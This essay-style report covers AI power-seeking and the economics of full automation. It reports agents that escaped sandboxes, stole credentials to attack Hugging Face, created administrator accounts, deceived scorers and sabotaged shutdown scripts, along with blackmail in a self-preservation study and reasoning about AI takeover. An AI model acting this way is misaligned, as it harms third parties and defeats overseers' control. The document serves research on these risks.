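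There are two reasons for caution. These were all OpenAI models, trained in similar ways, and on a sceptical view they all had the same final goal of earning a reward. OpenAI also found several of these cases by searching for this kind of behaviour, so they show that it occurs across different tasks but not how often.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. These reports don't show how common such behavior is, because they don't include the total number of runs. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including the motives behind them and how training produced those motives.

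### How many agents took part, and how far they went

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the main message board and 3.5% joined the attack on Hugging Face. If there were more, these shares were smaller. Many of the other agents may have had tasks they could solve, or may never have found the board.

Agents already on the board behaved very differently. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. These agents were not a random sample, since most had come to the board while looking for a way to cheat.

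A few agents showed some restraint. One decided that another agent was doing something malicious and refused to take part. A second had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed it as social engineering.

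No agent tried to warn a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one.

The agents gained more power, meaning the ability to do a wider range of things, than any one task required. In late June, before the Hugging Face attack, an agent used administrator rights over the shared software system to create a lasting user account. On 19 July agents went further and gained control of a large cluster of OpenAI's own computers. By 20 July OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

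But there is little sign that they sought power over people. Their deception mostly targeted the automated scorer and security software that blocked their next step. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak reasoning about avoiding detection by humans, though they warn that their search could have missed stronger examples. The incident supports the claim that capable agents will sometimes seek power, but it gives much less support to the stronger claim, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* disputes, that they would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

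### Agents that gave up their own runs

Self-preservation is usually the first convergent subgoal listed, but many of the agents took risks that were likely to end their own runs.

Some experiments needed a volunteer. For example, to find out whether the software under attack would reload in an easier version, an agent had to crash its own copy, which it could not recover if the plan failed. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little working time left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One agent agreed to an experiment that others hoped would reset its machine. It never reported back, and the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everybody not to repeat the experiment.

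Part of this roughly fits Bostrom's argument that an agent may lose little by stopping if it expects a duplicate to carry on with its goal. When another agent turned up with the same task and far more working time, the agent that founded the message board handed over its notes and let the newcomer take over the research.

The volunteers are more puzzling, because they were mostly helping agents with different tasks. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose. One wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent in that position needs to care only very slightly about the others for the sacrifice to be worthwhile, but if it cared solely about its own task, it would have no reason to volunteer. The most likely source of this concern for others is OpenAI's training in collaboration, although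 Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this.

So survival seems to have mattered to these agents mainly when it was useful, as we would expect if the instrumental argument is right. The incident is a poor test of whether they would resist people who tried to switch them off, because they never faced that choice. When Hugging Face revoked their access, the agents whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues quote either waited or told the board that the credentials had stopped working.

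### Earlier tests of self-preservation

In 2025 several groups designed scenarios to test self-preservation more directly. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

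The prompt set up much of this by giving the model a goal, putting the executive's plans in conflict with it, and leaving blackmail as the obvious way out. The rates therefore apply only to models in that situation and don't indicate how often it would arise. Another serious possibility is that the models were imitating fiction, where a compromising email that arrives just before a shutdown is a familiar kind of plot. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. It may behave better when it thinks it is being watched, or its statements about what is real may be part of the story it is telling.

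Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler test. It had a model work through some basic maths problems, then warned it that its computer would shut down if it asked for the next one. The model's instructions were to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Nobody had given these models a reason to value their own survival, but they still had problems to finish, so the test is relevant to whether models try to keep running in order to complete a task.

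Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models were trying to follow their instructions but had misjudged which one took priority. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, but not which mattered more. When the two researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting it. Palisade later reported that some other models, including Grok 4, still interfered with the shutdown when explicitly told not to, so ambiguous instructions probably don't explain every case.

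A model that disables its off-switch because it treats finishing the task as more important is still somewhat worrying. It is doing what Russell's coffee robot does, although a single clear sentence was enough to stop the model.

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from the same year, covers a wider range of subgoals, including self-replication. In one case, a model that had been asked to make money started to copy itself. The prompt had not told it to do so, which makes this a closer match to the convergence thesis than the blackmail scenario. It is still only weak evidence about motives. To show that the model copied itself to make money, one would have to change the task so that copies no longer helped, and see whether it stopped.

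## If machines could do every job, would people still be hired?

Some people would probably still be hired, but their wages might not be enough to live on. Suppose that machines can do every job better than people can, that AI doesn't seek power, and that everyone, including machines, respects property rights. Whether people are hired then depends on whether hiring them is profitable.

For about two centuries, economists have had a reason to think that hiring people would still be profitable even if machines could do every job. Their argument shows that people would have something useful to do, but not how much they would earn or who would get the rest of the income.

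### Trading with a better producer

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would. For example, a machine and a person could each spend a day either cooking meals or making circuit boards.

| | Meals per day | Boards per day | Boards given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

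The machine is ten times better at cooking and a hundred times better at making boards. But in the time each takes to cook a meal, the machine could make a whole board and the person only a tenth of one. The person therefore gives up fewer boards by cooking, and so has a comparative advantage in it.

Working alone and splitting the day evenly, the person would have 5 meals and half a board. If the person instead cooks all day, keeps 5 meals and trades the other 5 to the machine's owner for half a board each, the person has 5 meals and 2.5 boards. The owner is better off too, giving up 2.5 boards for meals that the machine would have taken as long to cook as to make 5 boards.

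The economics writer Noah Smith applied this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs. He borrows a textbook example of an investor who types faster than anyone else but hires a typist anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

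The investor needs a typist because there is only one of him. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, meaning a limit that applies to one producer but not the others. For AI, he thinks the constraint is computing power. However quickly companies build data centres, the supply of computing power is limited at any moment, and human brains and muscles don't use any of it.

In another of Smith's examples, the same computing power can run either an AI doctor for an appointment worth $1,000 or an AI engineer whose work is worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. Using the computing power for the AI doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering work to gain a $1,000 appointment, so it makes sense to let the human see the patient.

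### What happens as computing power grows

The human doctor keeps her job because the AI's time is worth more in engineering. With enough computing power, AI could do all the engineering work worth $2,000 an hour and still have time left over. If the best remaining use of that time is worth $900 an hour, an hour of the AI doctor's time costs $900 instead of $2,000, and the human doctor has to compete with that lower price.

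How much she can charge depends on whether several of her appointments can replace one of the AI's. If five of hers do as much good as one of the AI's, patients will pay up to a fifth of the AI's price for each of hers. But if a patient needs one excellent diagnosis, no number of ordinary appointments may provide it. In that case, she has to charge $800 less than the AI, the full difference in value.

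| Cost of AI time for one appointment | Most she can charge if five of her appointments equal one of the AI's | Most she can charge if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $900 | $180 | $100 |
| $800 | $160 | $0 |
| $100 | $20 | $0 |

In the last column, she loses her patients while AI time is still expensive. A finite supply of computing power isn't enough to protect her if the supply keeps growing.

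More generally, the wage for a task can't stay above the cost of the machine time that does the same work:

$$w \le h \times m$$

The hourly wage $w$ can be no higher than $hm$, where $h$ is the number of machine hours it takes to match an hour of human work and $m$ is the cost of a machine hour, including electricity. If the wage were higher, employers would rent the machine. Better software lowers $h$, and more plentiful chips lower $m$. If a machine needs 6 minutes to match an hour of human work and costs $30 an hour, the most a person could earn is $3 an hour. If it needs 3 minutes and costs $10 an hour, the most is 50 cents.

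Adding machines of the same kind can help workers up to a point. In the cooking example, the person sold meals for half a board each. Once there are so many machines that some of them cook too, a meal is worth a full board, because a machine could have made one board in the time it takes to cook a meal. The person can then earn 10 boards a day instead of 5, but no more than that, even if the owners add a million more machines and grow enormously rich.

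### When the wage doesn't cover the cost of living

A wage of 50 cents an hour would not necessarily mean poverty, because cheap machines would also make many goods cheap. Suppose food, clothes and housing took only machine time to produce. If machine time became ten times cheaper, wages and prices would both fall to a tenth of their old level, and workers could buy as much as before. They would be able to buy less only if software improved faster at doing their jobs than at making the things they buy.

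But food also takes land and heating takes energy, and data centres use both. If AI can use an acre or a kilowatt-hour to produce something very valuable, the owner can charge more for it, even as the ceiling on wages falls. At some point, a day's wages could be less than the cost of the land and energy needed to keep the worker alive for a day. Something like this happened to horses. They could still pull carts after lorries arrived, and there was presumably some job where their disadvantage was smallest, but most of them no longer earned enough to cover the cost of their feed.

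Steve Newman, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks Smith's reasoning fails for this kind of reason. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he argues that the reasoning depends on simplifying assumptions that break down once AI is strong enough. He then discussed it with Smith by email and published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. In it, he asks why someone who cared only about increasing wealth would spend resources on feeding and housing inefficient human workers, when the same farmland could hold solar panels and the same materials could go into robots or chip factories.

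Smith replied that this resembles a textbook case in which one person owns everything and everybody else starves. Economists would still call that outcome efficient, in the narrow sense that nobody could gain without the owner losing something. He agreed that comparative advantage protects people only if something limits computing power specifically, so that the owner can't convert all the energy people use into more of it. Whether there will be a natural limit of this kind depends on technology, and Newman doubts there will be.

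If it doesn't, Smith suggested that governments could cap the electricity that goes to data centres. They could also nationalise natural resources and pay the proceeds to the public, much as Alaska does with part of its oil revenue. The two men agreed that without any of these measures, a large part of the population could become very poor. Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills in every area.

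Smith's later comments are closer to Newman's view than his headline suggests. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he wrote that AI using up the land and energy people need was a greater economic danger than AI taking every job. He now presents the essay as a case for some legal limit on data centres. His argument for plentiful jobs therefore depends on a limit that doesn't yet exist and that data centre owners would have good reason to oppose.

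### How easily machines can replace people

Growth economists study this question using the elasticity of substitution between people and machines, which measures how readily firms change the mix when one becomes more expensive relative to the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, and firms then use 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If every taxi needs one driver however much drivers are paid, the elasticity is zero.

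The standard formula for output $Y$ from machines $K$ and workers $L$, with elasticity $\sigma$ and equal weight on each, is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When $\sigma$ is 1, this becomes $\sqrt{KL}$. Suppose an economy starts with one worker and one machine. Output is 1, and the worker earns half of it whatever the elasticity. The table shows the result after the number of machines rises to 100.

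| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the worker is the scarce ingredient, so output can never exceed 2 however many machines there are, and nearly all of it goes to the worker. Extra machines raise the labour share when the elasticity is below 1, leave it unchanged at 1, and reduce it above 1. Growiec and Prettner stress that the elasticity must also be above 1 for an economy to keep growing just by adding machines, although the exact threshold may be somewhat higher, depending on other features of the economy. At or below 1, continued growth also requires technology that makes workers more productive.

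Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. With an elasticity of substitution of 2 between machines and workers, the labour share drops from 50% to 9%, but the worker earns five and a half times as much. The wage stops rising only when machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

An elasticity above 1 doesn't establish Growiec and Prettner's prediction that people will eventually be unable to compete with machines on price. People would permanently lose that competition only if machines could replace them almost perfectly and machine time kept getting cheaper relative to the cost of supporting a person. Growiec and Prettner have some grounds for expecting the first condition to hold, since transformative AI can by definition do all the work. The second depends partly on land and energy, and they assume for simplicity that energy will not limit growth.

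### Restrepo's economy that would not miss us

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, asks what would happen in the long run if computers could do all valuable work and computing power grew without limit. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, separates what machines can do from what it is worth using them for. In his model, replacing one person at a given kind of work $\omega$ takes $\alpha(\omega)$ units of computing power. The total amount of that work is

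$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where $L(\omega)$ is the number of people doing it and $Q(\omega)$ is the computing power devoted to it. For physical work, $Q$ also covers the energy that the machines use.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Producing energy and feeding people are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing even if the amount of that work stays the same. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

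He proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Comparative advantage does not leave people any bottleneck work that only they do. Suppose people grew all the food and machines did everything else. Machine output would keep growing with computing power, while food output would depend on the number of farmers. Food would soon hold back the whole economy, so it would pay to use machines on farms too.

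Restrepo points out that comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise. In the original two-country example, one country must specialise, but a large enough partner can make both goods. The machines in the cooking example do the same once there are enough of them.

People who work alongside machines in this economy earn the value of the computing power they save. If a unit of computing power produces output worth $A$, the long-run wage for skill $s$ is

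$$W(s) = A \times \text{CEU}(s)$$

The second term, short for compute-equivalent units, is the computing power needed to replace a person at the most computation-heavy task the skill covers. The cost of that computing power is the same kind of ceiling as before. People whose work is not automated earn less than this, because automating it would be worthwhile at a higher wage.

Restrepo says that much of today's work may never be automated, because enough people will do it for less than the machine time would cost. They keep their jobs, but their pay stops rising with the economy. Fortune (2026) overstated the theory, reporting that it predicts most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace.

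Labour's share of income falls towards zero, because wages stay below a fixed ceiling while output keeps growing. It can't exceed people's share of total computing power, counting each person as the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second for a human brain, about $10^{21}$ for all present computers combined, and up to $10^{54}$ for computers in the very long run. If computers came anywhere near $10^{54}$, labour's share would be almost zero.

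By the same figures, this could take a while. Even at the low estimate, eight billion brains perform about $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations a second, 80,000 times as many as the computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would catch up in about 16 years. At 30% a year, the upper end of the historical range that Growiec and Prettner give for Moore's Law, they would take 43 years. But brain operations are a crude measure of what AI needs to do a person's job. If AI could do the work with a thousandth of the operations, the date would be much closer.

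Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no computing power at all. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as people used to. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy would already have made any change that raised output, so the workers must already earn at least as much as they would in the zone.

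This result is reassuring but has some large gaps. It covers workers as a group, so some could lose a great deal. It also assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if the people in the zone need land and energy, they have to outbid the AI economy for them. He thinks the possible loss is limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and land, and says that wages and income from resources such as land would still rise when counted together. But that wouldn't help a tenant whose wages fell while the landlord's income from rent rose.

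The transition to this economy could be smooth or abrupt. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, firms automate tasks gradually and wages adjust gradually too. If automation instead requires a better algorithm, workers with a skill that AI lacks may earn very high pay until somebody finds the algorithm, and then see their pay drop to the ceiling at once.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

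Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, describes economists' predictions about output after artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "radically assumption-sensitive". Predictions about wages are too. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use a single model to produce wage paths ranging from steady growth to collapse, mainly by changing how many hard tasks there are.

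One economic model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. As technology improves, machines can do more of these tasks, starting with those that need the least computing power. If there are always harder tasks that people can do, some work will always be left that only people can do. But if human abilities have a limit, machines will eventually pass it and be able to do every task that people can.

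Wages can collapse well before that. At first, people do only the tasks that machines can't, and they are scarce enough to earn more than machines do. As those tasks become fewer, more workers crowd into each of them. Eventually there are more workers than the remaining tasks need, and some have to work on tasks that machines also do. From then on, a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital (machines, computers and other equipment). With $K$ units of capital and $L$ of labour, this happens once the automated share of tasks reaches

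$$\frac{K}{K+L}$$

With equal amounts of capital and labor, the threshold is 50%. With ten times as much capital as labor, it is about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example of the second case, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, which would give workers good reason for optimism, but soon afterwards wages fall by about 85%.

Because more capital moves the threshold up, Korinek and Suh describe the process as a race between automation and investment. They simulate four versions.

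| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Gone in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Gone in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

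Even when the wage collapses, it doesn't fall to zero. With the values Korinek and Suh use, it falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. The final wage is exactly what workers would earn in the model if machines could do nothing.

Most of the apparent conflict with Restrepo's more optimistic result comes from a difference in baselines. Restrepo compares workers' total pay with what they would get in a world without computing power, whereas Korinek and Suh describe a fall from the higher pay that partial automation had made possible. People could be no worse off than if computers had never existed and still lose most of their pay within a few years.

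Limited natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After about 25 years, labour is no longer scarce, even though some tasks still require people. This supports Smith's and Newman's concern about land and energy. But automated research could raise the productivity of everything, including human work, and wages with it.

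Anton Korinek put it more bluntly in an interview, saying that once AI can substitute for workers and keeps getting cheaper, wages would decline "in tandem", according to a transcript from The Singju Post. His model with Suh doesn't quite imply this, since wages in it drop to a fixed level and stay there. They would keep falling if machines needed less and less computing power to do a person's work, which is a plausible but additional assumption.

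### Work that people want a person to do

The wage ceiling exists because a machine can supply the same thing for less. It doesn't apply when the buyer wants a person to do the work. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, but chess fans still follow human players. Some customers will pay extra for a suit because a tailor made it by hand.

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society reserves for people even though machines could do it. They give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep rising even after full automation becomes possible.

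Some of this demand is a matter of taste and some of principle. A café customer who likes having a human barista may stop caring if the coffee costs three times as much. A defendant may believe that only another person has the right to send her to prison, however accurate a machine might be. Jobs that depend on such a principle should last longer, unless the principle is really about results. For example, someone who wants human judges because they explain their decisions well might switch to a machine that explained them better.

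Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if AI did the work sufficiently better. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from much better AI treatment because it lacked the human touch. In his model, the human touch makes a job expensive to automate, but enough computing power can always make up for the lack of it.

Restrepo's assumption that machines can replicate all work seems right for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but wrong for a chess tournament, where no amount of computing power can turn a program into a human player. If there are services like the tournament, his assumption fails for them, and his ceiling on wages doesn't apply. How much we can learn about pay from his result therefore depends on how much people would spend on such services.

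The economists Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind, and Phil Trammell, of the research group Epoch, discussed this question with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026. They started with what would still be scarce in a highly automated economy, because income tends to go to whoever supplies what is scarce. One candidate is the "relational sector", the services that people value because a person provides them.

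Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then raises output to 1,000 and takes over everything except relational services. If people spend 10% of all income on these services, wages come to 100. Workers earn two thirds more than before, although their share of income has fallen from 60% to 10%. If people spend only 2%, wages come to 20, a third of what they were before AI.

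The result depends heavily on what the machines' owners want. Patel, Imas and Trammell also discuss the possibility that some people or AIs value accumulating wealth for its own sake. Such owners would presumably spend their profits on more machines instead of live music or personal trainers, so very little of their income would reach workers.

Relational work might not employ many people, either. Millions can watch a chess final that needs only two players. Teaching and care would probably support more jobs, since one person can give real attention to only a few others at a time. But if workers from every other occupation moved into them, they would compete with one another and push pay down, even if the preference for people protected them from competition with machines.

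### Income from ownership

In all these models, income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of machines, computing power and natural resources. A household that owns enough of these could become richer even if all its members lost their jobs, while one that owns nothing depends on wages or on what others give it. The labour share measures only the share of income that people receive for working, so it could fall to zero in a country where everyone lives well.

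Restrepo suggests paying for a universal income out of the gains from AI, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. Smith thinks sharing the income from natural resources would be easier than collectivising the ownership of AI, and expects the same result in the long run. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation to protect wages could benefit workers considerably, but the economy would lose a growing part of its potential output.

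If output grew enough, sharing the gains might not take a very large transfer. In the pessimistic version of the relational example, workers receive 20 out of 1,000 and owners receive 980. If a government collected a fifth of the owners' income and divided it among everyone else, they would have 216 including wages, compared with the 60 they earned before AI. But a government can collect this only from owners it can tax. A country whose people had lost their jobs to AI running in data centres abroad might have very little to share.

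## Would a power-seeking AI trade with people or take what they have?

Economists who forecast wages after full automation usually assume that everyone, including machines, respects property rights. A power-seeking AI would gain something from trading with people, but it might also gain from robbing them. It would respect property rights only if its goals required it to or if doing so served its goals better than the alternatives.

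Let $V$ be the value to the AI of what people hold, such as land, energy and computers. Let $p$ be its chance of succeeding if it tries to take these things, and $C$ the cost of the conflict, including whatever it expects to lose if it fails. Let $G$ be everything it expects to gain from trading with people instead. If it cares about nothing else, it takes rather than trades when

$$pV - C > G$$

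The table uses invented numbers.

| The AI | $V$ | $p$ | $C$ | Value of taking | Value of trading ($G$) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 5% | 20 | −15 | 10 | Trade |
| About as strong as humanity | 100 | 50% | 45 | 5 | 10 | Trade |
| Very strong | 100 | 99% | 1 | 98 | 10 | Take |
| Very strong, with very productive people | 100 | 99% | 1 | 98 | 120 | Trade |

The weak AI trades because it would probably lose a fight. The evenly matched one might win, but it would lose too much in the war. The very strong AI is nearly certain to succeed and would lose almost nothing, so its choice depends on whether $V$ is greater than $G$. After subtracting what they consume to stay alive, people would have to supply it with more than it could make by using their land and energy itself. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee this, because it shows only that trading is better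 than not trading.

As an AI grows stronger, $p$ rises and $C$ falls. If it also learns to do the work that people do for it, $G$ falls too.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of an agent choosing what to do with places it may not care about. They divide the universe into regions, one of which could be the region where people live. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions use up resources, such as energy, and some produce them. The agent can spend resources from one region in any other, and this is the only way that regions affect one another. At the end, the agent scores the final state $s_i$ of each region and adds up the scores:

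$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. Its only possible reason to act there is then to get resources for use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and produces some more. Building solar panels is an example, since panels take energy to make but eventually generate more than that. They prove that an agent will always extract resources from a region it is indifferent to if it can start a cheap lunch there with resources it isn't using elsewhere, and if the resources it gains let it achieve more in the other regions than it could without them. An agent that cares about the region a little will still extract resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that anything in the region could matter to it.

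They illustrate the model with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0101, and the agent cares only about another region, which reads 0000. Using only its own region, the agent would burn two bits to flip the other two and finish with two 1s. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can flip all four of its own. An agent that cared more about the people's region than its own would turn the people's region into 1111, so people who liked 0101 would lose in both cases.

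The physicist Frank Tipler argues that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent with access to the asteroid belt could use Earth as well. Anyone claiming that it would spare Earth would have to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. They doubt this, because an average square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and carries about $10^8$ joules of energy in living matter. Burning all of that living matter would therefore release about ten days' worth of sunlight at once. Soares makes the same comparison in *But why would the AI kill us?*, though he says he is quoting the figure from memory.

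The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because "extracting resources" covers any action that leaves the agent with more of them. Buying grain from a farmer would count as much as seizing the farm. The agent does whichever gains it more, as in the inequality. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, makes much the same point, that rational agents cooperate only for as long as force would gain them less.

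Others have argued that cooperation is a convergent subgoal, so intelligent machines would tend to become ethical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is reasonable only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Their own model doesn't describe that situation well. The agent always finds the best plan and knows what each action will lead to, so in effect $p$ is either 0 or 1. They admit that the model is crude when several powerful agents compete. It is therefore more informative about an AI that is sure to win than about one that might lose.

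### Would a superintelligence leave Earth some sunlight?

Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light (about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$), so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, does not find this reassuring, though some people do.

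Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), compares asking a superintelligence to spare Earth with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would send the money. Likewise, even if sparing Earth took only a tiny share of an AI's resources, the AI would still need some reason to do it.

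People might offer to buy Earth's sunlight from an AI. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault would get $77 worth of enjoyment from it, he can buy one for less elsewhere. An AI would accept the deal only if people used the sunlight to make something it valued more than anything it could make with the same sunlight, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do that. He points out that Europeans could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

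Yudkowsky expects an AI to want all the sunlight instead of settling for a few gigawatts because companies train AI on hard problems, and persistence helps to solve them. When OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking exercise in 2024, the computer it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Training on hard problems is a good reason to expect AI that keeps trying when a task is difficult, but a persistent agent with a modest goal may still need little energy.

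Several commenters thought the essay left out the best reason for hope, that an AI might care slightly about people. One of them cited the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who take this possibility seriously. Very little concern would be enough if sparing Earth took so little of the AI's resources. Another commenter estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.06% of his fortune. That is more than a million times the share of sunlight the AI would give up by sparing Earth. Someone else pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, and that Arnault might well agree to such a request.

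Yudkowsky agrees that a very small amount of concern for us would save us. But in a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, he argues that making an AI care a little is as hard as making it care completely. Similarly, he says, somebody must write all of Windows 11 even if a computer will run it only a tiny fraction of the time.

The comparison is convincing if an AI can care about human welfare only when developers specify it exactly. It is less convincing for a system that learns from human writing and feedback, since it might pick up many human values, even if imperfectly. A partial copy of those values could still be dangerous. One commenter suggests that an AI with a slight liking for happy people might prefer to fill the world with chips that imitate the part of a brain it likes.

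The concern must also be strong enough to outweigh what the AI would give up at the time. Once a superintelligence has surrounded the Sun, letting sunlight reach Earth would take less than a billionth of its energy. Before then, Earth holds nearly all the factories, metals and power stations it can reach, so leaving them alone would mean giving up much more. Yudkowsky mentions that using up the energy on Earth's surface would let an AI begin spreading through space slightly sooner. If the AI had no rivals and its plans ran for billions of years, it would lose almost nothing from a short delay, so slight concern might again be enough, but it might not be if the AI were impatient or in a race.

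### How an AI could come to be in charge

Growiec and Prettner give two reasons to expect that AI would take over the most important decisions. The economic reason is that AI decides faster and more cheaply than people do. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, so even reluctant firms hand decisions over. The technological reason is that developers train AI to earn rewards on many kinds of tasks. Growiec and Prettner expect this training to produce forward-looking agents that will do whatever earns the reward. Instrumental convergence would then bring those agents into conflict with people over energy and raw materials. The two also expect a takeover to be permanent, because AI abilities would keep growing much faster than human ones.

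The two reasons reinforce each other. If people have already let an AI run the power grid, the factories and some of the weapons because it was convenient, the AI has a high $p$ and a low $C$ before any conflict begins.

They organise the possible outcomes as a tree with four branching points. Transformative AI arrives with probability $p_1$. If it does, it takes over with probability $p_2$. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability $p_3$. If they don't, there is still a probability $p_4$ that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. After a takeover, people are safe only if the AI has neither fault, so the chance of doom is

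$$P_{\text{doom}} = p_1\, p_2 \left[\,1 - (1-p_3)(1-p_4)\,\right]$$

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer such figures only as illustrations and know of no expert estimates for the separate steps. The other branches are much better for people. Without transformative AI, the economy grows much as before. If it arrives but people stay in charge, growth is faster but not explosive, because slow human decisions limit it. The best case is a takeover by an AI that shares human goals and can be corrected.

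In some of their routes to disaster, the AI isn't indifferent to people and could be trying to help them, so an offer of trade wouldn't prevent the harm. It might look after only part of what people need and neglect, say, fresh water or breathable air. It might count something deadly as a benefit, such as a new addictive drug. It might also stop working after people had forgotten how to live without it.

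Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption a planner acting for all humanity would give up to avoid extinction. Suppose AI raises growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. At that growth rate consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so people would be only about seven years behind where they could have been. The results depend mainly on risk aversion, $\theta$, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The 87.5% figure assumes that $\theta$ is 1, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, without limit. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, welfare has a ceiling, so great wealth can't make up for much risk. The highest chance of immediate extinction at which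 the planner would still build the AI falls from about 45% to 0.28%.

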